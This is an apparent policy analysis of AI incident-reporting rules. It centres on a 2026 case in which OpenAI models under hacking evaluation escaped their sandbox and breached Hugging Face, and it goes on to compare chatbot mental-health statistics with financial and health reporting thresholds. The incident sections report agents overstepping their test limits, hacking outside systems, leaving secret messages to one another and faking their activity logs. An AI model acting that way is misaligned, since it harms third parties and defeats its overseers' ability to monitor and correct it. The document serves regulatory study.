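In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody, and the known financial damage was small. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", but California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's frontier AI law.

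### What happened, and who noticed

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not yet know whose model had powered the agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agent had run on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it was testing the most they could do. The models searched for the test answers and took them from Hugging Face's production database.

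The size of the event depends on what one counts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions. The news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI counts one company whose platform the models compromised, plus four accounts on four other services, two of which the models only read.

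The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the breach. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) mentions only Hugging Face and says that no customer data was stolen. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) says that the models also breached four other platforms. The breach had one victim or five, depending on whether misusing one customer's account counts as breaching the whole service.

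Accounts differ on when OpenAI first noticed the problem. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, says that OpenAI learned of the issue only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI's July statement says that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) then reported, citing OpenAI's technical report, that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. These accounts could all be roughly true if OpenAI saw agents misbehaving on its own network without knowing that they would reach another company.

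If a 15-day reporting limit had run from the June alarm, a report would have been due on 12 July, before Hugging Face announced anything. If it had run from 16 July, OpenAI's public statement would have met it with ten days to spare. A rule that starts the clock at "discovery" therefore needs to define what the developer must have discovered.

### The same breach under each set of rules

| Rules | What triggers them | Result for the breach |
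|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Harm of a listed kind | The monitor labels it an incident |
| MIT five-level scale | Nothing; the scale rates any recorded incident | Level 1 or 2 for financial loss, if the clean-up cost no more than $1 million |
| OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Far below |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or very large losses | Not reportable, according to state officials |
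| New York and Illinois laws | Almost the same as California's | Not yet in force; probably the same result |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm of a listed kind | Disputed |
| US federal law | No clear duty to report such an escape | No report clearly required |
| A rule for any loss of control | The event itself | Reportable at once |

The OECD's monitor and the EU AI Act both list disruption of critical infrastructure as a kind of harm. The monitor's software classed the breach as an incident because the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The breach falls outside the Act's category, which covers only serious and irreversible disruption, because Hugging Face contained the attack within days.

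### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every security breach involving an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the breach with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three did not apply because they require actual harm. The fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer, requires no harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

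The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception. This is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the breach arguably falls outside this exclusion. They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, because in July the public evidence didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

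That evidence arrived in late August, about two weeks after Snow spoke. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs are hard to describe as anything but deception. The remaining question is whether the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

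Arnold and Llerena think this condition is the hardest to meet. A breach that did limited damage is far less serious than one that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property, and most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences somewhat. A regulator could answer that SB 53 names cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as a route to catastrophe, and that OpenAI's models had just carried one out. Both readings are reasonable, which makes it hard for a company to recognise within 15 days that it has a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the condition is circular, because a developer has to know whether the risk has risen before it must report, but officials need the report to find out.

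Without a mandatory report, the public had to rely on what OpenAI chose to release. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. A report under SB 53 would not have supplied the missing information, because the state's form requires so little detail. With a lower threshold, the state would have learned that something had happened, but officials would still have needed the power to ask questions.

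### Whether EU law required a report

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, and that it remains unclear whether the company was legally required to. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews described the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied about their incidents as voluntary disclosures. OpenAI's July statement doesn't mention notifying the AI Office.

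Fischer and Presta consider the breach arguably outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, no violation of fundamental rights and no obvious serious harm to property. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The code may therefore be the clearest reason to report, although it is a weaker basis than the Act.

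The other dispute is whether the Act covers models still being tested. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, which does not really describe an escape.

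This argument is strongest for the research prototype. OpenAI described only that model as "pre-release" and said GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The exemption for testing before release is a weaker excuse if a model already on sale took part in the attack. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An attack by unreleased models alone would be harder to fit under the Act, and developers usually test the most capable models before selling them.

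Two later cases suggest that OpenAI has no settled test either. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and made about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes no theft and no measurable harm, yet OpenAI filed a report. It filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. The AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but without a report it had no formal account of what OpenAI planned to change.

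### Twenty visa applications

Other developers soon disclosed similar events. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised.

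In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. The harm is close to zero by any unit in the laws and scales described so far. Nobody died, and the applications probably took up an hour or two of an official's time. But the event is useful to safety engineers because the same mistake on a page that moves money or cancels a benefit could hurt someone.

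The breach also shows why "loss of control" is difficult to use in a law. If the model believed the website was a practice copy, it may have been following its instructions exactly, and a rule about models escaping control might not cover the case. A rule about models under test acting on real outside systems would cover it without anyone having to decide what the model believed.

### Reporting the event, whatever the harm

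Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report loss of control and theft of a model even if no harm follows. Other fields have long had similar rules. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype within 24 hours of assessing the evidence, because one case may mean that an outbreak has already begun. Gomez and colleagues took the smallpox rule as their model.

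COVID-19 was not on that list in 2019. The regulations require a country to notify the WHO of an unlisted event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

A version for AI could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the event was unexpected, whether it reached beyond the developer, and whether other organisations needed to change their defences. For the Hugging Face breach, the answer would be no to the first question and yes to at least two of the others, which would make it reportable without a count of deaths or an estimate of repair costs. The visa applications would probably qualify too, since they were unexpected and reached a government's website. The questions would still require some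 judgement, because some people would consider reporting the applications a sensible early warning and others a waste of an official's time.

Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. US aircraft operators must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board about listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

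In *AI near misses*, Tsipursky proposes that Australia extend to AI the near-miss reporting it already uses in aviation, healthcare and workplace safety. Küsters draws a different lesson from aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. That precedent fits the Hugging Face case well because the danger came from a test.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on confidentiality. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report of 700 agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news. Removing names would protect an individual engineer better than it would protect the company.

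A near-miss rule could have produced a report before the harm. On 27 June, agents were moving through OpenAI's network in ways their developers had not intended but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. With a 72-hour deadline, California would have received the report by 30 June. It is far from certain that state officials could have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the test continue. But an official with no stake in finishing the test might have asked why it was still running.

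### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback of a duty to report every deception is the number of reports it could produce. METR found earlier in 2026 that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer runs a million automated tests a week and a model gets around a restriction in one of every 10,000, that company would file 100 reports a week, nearly all of them trivial. Küsters raises the same problem for developers' own monitoring, where a warning sign that appears across millions of records is of little use as an alarm.

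Arnold and Llerena propose limiting urgent reports and collecting the rest periodically. A developer could send a short notice of a serious event, then a full account after fixing the problem. It could combine lesser events into anonymous totals. The 100 weekly cases would then become one line in a quarterly summary, and officials could see from it whether the rate was rising.

Vague definitions are harder to deal with. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control and deception, and also of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. These criteria describe well what a government would want to know, but a company lawyer would find them harder to apply than "bodily injury". To address this, they would let an agency write and revise detailed rules. One such rule could require a report whenever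 a model enters another organisation's computer system without permission. Such an intrusion is fairly easy to recognise, and the rule would have covered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the companies that Anthropic's and Google's models hacked.

California already has a similar disclosure rule for data breaches. KQED notes that hacked companies must reveal a breach even without evidence that anyone has used the stolen data. But that duty falls on the hacked company, so it gives an AI developer no reason to check whether its own models have escaped.

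Fear of liability may be the most serious obstacle to voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information get more scrutiny than those that stay silent, and OpenAI's experience supports this. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach in July, and by November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit may be justified, but another developer's lawyers could conclude from it that staying silent carries less legal risk.

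A mandatory rule reduces this disadvantage because a company that stays silent breaks the law, but it cannot remove the incentive to avoid looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena note that if the duty to report depends on a risk assessment, a company can escape it by assessing less, so they want minimum standards for the assessments. They also propose keeping trade secrets confidential. Aviation's waiver of penalties would be harder to copy because it excludes accidents, and a breach that has already harmed another company looks more like an accident than a near miss.

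A developer cannot report something it has not seen, even if it has good incentives to report. Outside researchers found the German wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

### What governments did next

The EU responded with powers that depend on a model's capability. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said such requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had judged the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a Euronews story.

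These powers partly make up for the unclear reporting duty, because the AI Office can question a provider without first proving that a serious incident occurred. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers. According to Fortune, the Commission is also adding 38 people to the office and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. If the lawyers are right that models under test are exempt, the powers may be weakest for the models that caused the incidents.

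California's lawsuit responds to harm that has already happened. It could force OpenAI to explain the breach in court, but it creates no duty for the next developer to tell the state anything. Changing SB 53 would create such a duty, and OpenAI has asked for a change. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". The phrase doesn't specify whether a report should depend on harm, an event or a capability. Expanding safeguards alone would make little difference to what the state learns about an incident like this one. The amendment would also have to remove the requirement that loss of control cause injury.

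At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a voluntary agreement to adopt four layers of controls and audits. These commitments apply all the time, whether or not a harm or event has occurred. An auditor might find an escape that the company had missed or chosen not to report. Incident reports serve a different function, because they have to arrive while other companies can still protect themselves.

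OpenAI's disclosure procedure comes closest to a trigger based on the event, because it covers unexpected behaviour that has harmed nobody. OpenAI promised the procedure after confirming the wiki incident and published it later in September. The New York and Illinois laws will bring shorter deadlines in January, but they use essentially the same definition as California's law, and California's officials said this breach did not meet it.

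## ChatGPT users in distress: counting the people affected

Unlike the Hugging Face breach, the harm that chatbots may do to their users' mental health often has no beginning, end or known victim, so the natural unit is the number of people affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The figures come to more than a million people a week, but they don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed.

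### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of three kinds of sensitive conversation, had clinicians review them, and estimated how often such conversations occur in real use. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the estimates as percentages. The headcounts in the table assume 800 million weekly users, the number chief executive Sam Altman claimed earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

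| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Headcount | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Adding the headcounts could count some people more than once, because one user can belong to more than one group. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

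Gomez and colleagues cite about 500,000 weekly users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. That figure is too low because it is based on 0.07% of users, a share that covers only psychosis and mania. Including users who show signs of suicidal planning would raise it to between 1.2 million and 1.76 million.

### Why neither number measures harm

A company could quote the estimate as 0.07% of users to suggest that the problem is rare, while a critic could quote it as 560,000 people to suggest that it is huge. Neither number separates harm that ChatGPT caused from illness that users already had. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society. Suppose that, without chatbots, 0.1% of people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT's users would then include 800,000 such people even if it affected no one. The number who show signs in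 their chats could be higher if distressed people are more likely to confide in a chatbot, or lower if they hide their symptoms from it.

Detection errors can also distort the count. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare cases. Suppose 240,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system found 80% of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 192,000 people correctly and about 400,000 wrongly. The total of about 592,000 would be close to the headcount in the table, but two-thirds of it would be false alarms. A system that missed most real cases would instead make the count too low. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the system's error rates, so outsiders can't correct for either problem.

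The estimates also lack a comparison group. Of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, ChatGPT might have made 10,000 worse and persuaded 100,000 to seek help, or the reverse, and the published figures would be the same. A company could release an ordinary update to randomly chosen users first and compare their later distress with everyone else's. That would show how the two versions differ in their effects, but not the effect of using a chatbot rather than not using one.

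OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies come closer to measuring what the product contributes to harm. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Such an update could prevent harm without changing the 0.15% figure, because that figure is based on what users write, not on how ChatGPT answers. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's replies met the standards, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

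### Deaths that become incidents

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. A case like this fits an incident database well because it has a victim, a date, an identifiable system and court documents. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm, so its editors don't have to wait for a court to decide how much a chatbot contributed.

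For their psychological case, Gomez and colleagues cite Incident 1253 in the database, which they describe as a pattern across several chatbot providers, with reported deaths and hospitalizations. The database counts this pattern as one incident, the same as a single death. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report of either. Under the EU AI Act, a single death or a severe psychological illness can be a serious incident, but somebody would have to link each case to the AI system.

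Lawsuits also give an incomplete count of deaths. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations and suspects a connection, so the total depends partly on whether families can get into the person's phone. Even so, individual cases influence legislators. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became a law named after Raine cited "several high-profile incidents" of self-harm and suicide, along with research on how addictive chatbots are.

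### How badly, for how long, and who

Even an accurate count of people affected would give very different harms equal weight. Someone who prefers ChatGPT to an evening with friends and someone who has given up a marriage for it would each add one to the count of emotionally attached users. Health statisticians can weigh illness against death, but they need data on severity and duration, which a headcount leaves out.

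OpenAI's weekly figures don't show how long the distress lasts. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for a year is 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, it is about 62 million. The true total is presumably somewhere in between, and it affects what kind of help is needed. A small group in lasting crisis needs continuing care, while a large group with one bad week each may mostly need a good reply at the right moment.

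The percentages also don't separate teenagers from adults, or people with a history of psychosis from people without one. They leave out anyone who isn't a user, such as the relatives of someone who has a breakdown.

### Anthropic's count of conversations

Anthropic has published figures that look similar but measure "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025.

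One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three risks. It also rated four conditions that might make those risks worse: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

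| OpenAI's category | Nearest category in the Anthropic study | Why they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania: 0.07% of weekly users | Severe potential for distorted beliefs: 0.076% of conversations | Anthropic's category depends on what the AI confirms or makes up, and the user need not be ill |
| Suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% of weekly users | Severe vulnerability: about 0.3% of conversations | Anthropic's category also covers abuse and other acute crises |
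| Emotional attachment: 0.15% of weekly users | Severe attachment, and severe dependence: each above 0.01% of conversations | Anthropic rates these separately |

OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people and Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, so the near match is a coincidence. In the Anthropic study, 1,000 flagged conversations could come from 1,000 people or from 50 people with 20 each. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which, because they could not follow users from one conversation to the next. They estimate that at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs, but that estimate can't be converted into a number of people either.

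The study goes further than OpenAI's figures by counting conversations with signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of them. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to tell the chatbot what happened. These figures connect outcomes to the AI's replies, but they can't show what the same people would have done without Claude.

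In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect changes in the models, in who rates conversations, or in how willing people are to confide in an AI.

### Ten incidents put through eight questions

OpenAI's figures also supplied one of the ten cases that Gomez and colleagues put through their escalation framework, a flowchart with eight criteria:

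1. Did AI contribute to the event?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as many rules exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 of 5?
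6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in one of three ways. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
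|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Severity of the pooled images |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severity of the pooled conversations |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
| Pro-Kremlin websites plant false claims in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
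| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |

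In the last case, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the user's violent conversations, so a better procedure might have saved lives. But the framework's first criterion is whether AI contributed to the harm, not whether an AI company missed a chance to prevent it.

From these cases Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that cause regulators to miss incidents. First, the rules mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, even when only the developer can see the danger and the harm happens somewhere else. Second, they apply to incidents one at a time. Third, they treat every harm as a discrete event. Fourth, they set thresholds that don't work in practice, either because a developer cannot test whether they have been met, as with the EU's breaches of fundamental rights, or because they leave a wide range of harms uncovered. For example, a data breach that caused documented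 psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both of SB 53's thresholds.

Gomez and colleagues trace these problems to a lack of definitions and data. A threshold needs an agreed definition of the harm, and that definition is useful only if somebody has data to apply it to. Legislators therefore tend to write thresholds for deaths and property damage, which already have definitions, and leave out psychological harm.

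Ten cases can show that a rule sometimes fails, but not how often. Gomez and colleagues picked the cases to cover different risks, so they are not a sample of AI incidents in general, and the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The team also tested its own framework, without an independent list of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. For example, they classed the agent that attacked a programmer as a loss-of-control case but put the case on alert instead of escalating it at once. The psychological case, like Grok's, reached only level 3 on the written severity scale, so escalating it also required judgment. They propose exercises with a wider range of participants as the next step.

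### Reporting a change in the rate

Psychological harm from chatbots is ongoing, so Gomez and colleagues propose that companies report it only when its rate departs from an agreed baseline.

For example, a hypothetical chatbot's detection system flags 0.150% of users for signs of suicidal planning in an ordinary week. The company and its regulator agree that the company must report if the rate is at least 15% above this baseline in any week, or at least 5% above it for four weeks in a row.

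| Week | Users | Flagged users | Rate | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 150,000 | 0.150% | No |
| 2 | 120 million | 180,000 | 0.150% | No |
| 3 | 120 million | 216,000 | 0.180% | Yes, 20% above the baseline |
| 4 | 120 million | 192,000 | 0.160% | No |
| 5 | 120 million | 192,000 | 0.160% | No |
| 6 | 120 million | 192,000 | 0.160% | Yes, fourth raised week in a row |

In week 2 the system flags 30,000 more people, but only because the chatbot has gained users. In week 3 it flags 36,000 more than the baseline predicts. The cause might be a new model released that week, but it might also be a widely reported suicide, an influx of younger users or a change to the detection system. A report would therefore start an investigation but would not prove that the chatbot had hurt anyone.

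The same rule would work less well for small companies. A chatbot with 100,000 users would expect to flag 150 people a week, and chance alone would push that number 15% above the baseline once or twice a year. Small companies would need a wider margin or a longer period. Gomez and colleagues note that developers will probably need to combine their data to get reliable baselines.

Before that can happen, developers need common categories. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could monitor operational losses against a tolerance only after the international Basel II rules gave them standard types of loss to report. OpenAI's "emotional reliance" and Anthropic's "attachment" are still defined separately, and both companies' published figures come from one-off studies, not a continuous record.

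### Thresholds for financial firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the full list of thresholds under DORA, the EU's law on digital failures at financial firms:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Transactions | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
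| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for critical functions |
| Spread | Two or more member states |
| Cost to the firm | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, or a likely loss of clients or breach of regulations |
| Data | Loss or corruption that harms the business or its compliance |

A firm must report an incident as major if it affects critical services and passes at least two thresholds. Malicious access that could lead to data loss is enough on its own, because an intruder may do serious damage before anyone can measure it.

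The 10% client threshold works for a small bank, while the 100,000-client threshold catches an incident at a large bank that affects many people but only a small share of its clients. The 560,000 ChatGPT users would exceed the second threshold, even though they are only 0.07% of the total.

DORA also requires firms to combine smaller incidents if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and would together count as major. Suppose a software fault stops 60,000 of a bank's 2 million clients from making payments in March, at a cost of €60,000, and does the same to a different 60,000 in June. Neither failure alone passes the threshold for clients or cost, but together they pass both, with 120,000 clients affected and a cost of €120,000. Firms must check for such patterns every month. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal a serious weakness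 in how a firm manages risk.

However, DORA's thresholds apply only to incidents. Distress among chatbot users would pass those for clients affected, duration and geographical spread every week. The closer precedents for a baseline are the monitoring of fraud losses and the Bank of England's "impact tolerances", which mark the point at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable.

### Can a baseline make harm acceptable?

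The most serious objection to a baseline is that it treats existing harm as normal. In the invented example, 150,000 people a week could show signs of suicidal planning for years without triggering a report. A moving baseline is worse. If the company reset it each quarter to the previous quarter's average, the rate could rise by 3% a quarter without triggering a report, and after three years it would be 43% higher.

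The Bank of England's approach suggests an answer, because a tolerance describes what is acceptable rather than what is usual. A regulator could keep the original baseline to detect sudden changes and set a separate limit, below the current rate, that companies would have to reach by a given date. For chatbots, the limit should probably apply to bad replies, since a company controls how its model responds but not how many of its users are ill.

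The other objection is that only the companies hold the data. A developer that wanted to avoid reports could define distress narrowly or stop looking for it, and one that improved its detection would find more cases and might trigger its own alarm. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones for this kind of reason. Running the old and new detection systems on the same conversations for a few weeks would show how much of a rise was real. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could apply the same test. Outside auditors could too, but they would need access to conversations, and few users would want strangers reading their most private ones. The Anthropic team partly avoided this problem with software that summarises groups of conversations without showing researchers the originals.

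### What chatbot laws make companies count

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. All twelve require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help. At least three also require a count, as Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, shows:

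| | What companies count | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referral notices in the previous calendar year | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data | Yearly reports from 1 July 2027 |
| Oregon | Crisis referrals in the previous calendar year | The public, on a website, by 31 December each year | Law takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Crisis referral notices in the previous calendar year | The public, on the company's website and in its app | Law takes effect 1 January 2027 |

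A referral count shows whether a company's safety procedure operates at all, but it measures distress poorly and doesn't measure harm. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,500 users in crisis. One detects 90% of them and refers each of those people three times, making 4,050 referrals. The other detects 10% and refers each once, making 150. Treating referrals as a measure of danger would make the second chatbot look safer, even though it missed 1,350 people in crisis.

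Dividing referrals by users would help a little, but California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), says the report may include "only" the referral count and the company's procedures, which excludes the number of users. A yearly total would also hide a sudden rise like the one in week 3 of the example. An earlier draft of the law would have required yearly reports of "suicide-related interactions", according to a July 2025 California Legislature analysis, which would have been closer to a measure of how common such conversations are.

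The law named after Adam Raine, which California's governor signed in September 2026, requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, Lecher reports. Companies must also publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). An auditor could check how well detection works, which a referral count cannot show.

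New York's law, signed in October, creates a public website for complaints about chatbots. Complaints can reveal harm that a company's system misses, but only if users or their families recognise it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher-than-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who are grateful to a chatbot for confirming a delusion are unlikely to file a complaint.

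## The disability-adjusted life year: how health statistics weigh illness against death

Counting distressed users treats one bad week the same as a lasting breakdown. Health statisticians faced a similar problem in the early 1990s and solved part of it by counting time instead of people. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost, either because someone died early or because they lived with an illness. The measure puts a fatal car crash and a month of depression on the same scale. Unlike the value of a statistical life, it isn't expressed in money.

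### What death counts hid

The World Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study in the early 1990s, and researchers at Harvard and the World Health Organization (WHO) carried it out. According to *The evolution of the Global Burden of Disease framework*, it covered more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight regions. The results, combined with research on cost-effectiveness, were meant to show which treatments countries at different stages of development should pay for. That required a unit for comparing treatments as different as a measles vaccine and care for schizophrenia. *Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium* adds that the Bank also needed to compare countries, so fairness between them was central to the design.

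Deaths could not serve as that unit, because back pain, blindness and depression can disable people for decades without killing them. The study's 1996 edition estimated that psychiatric and neurological conditions caused little more than 1% of deaths in 1990 but almost 11% of DALYs, so a health minister who looked only at deaths would have seen little reason to fund psychiatric care.

Recent editions use a narrower category of mental disorders, which leaves out dementia, epilepsy, and alcohol and drug use. *Importance of providing pharmaceutical care for patients using psychotropic medicines* puts this category at 3.1% of DALYs in 1990 and 4.9% in 2019, and *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories* puts it at 5.4% in 2021. The 11% and 3.1% figures both describe 1990, so they differ because of changes in categories, data and method, not because people's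 health changed.

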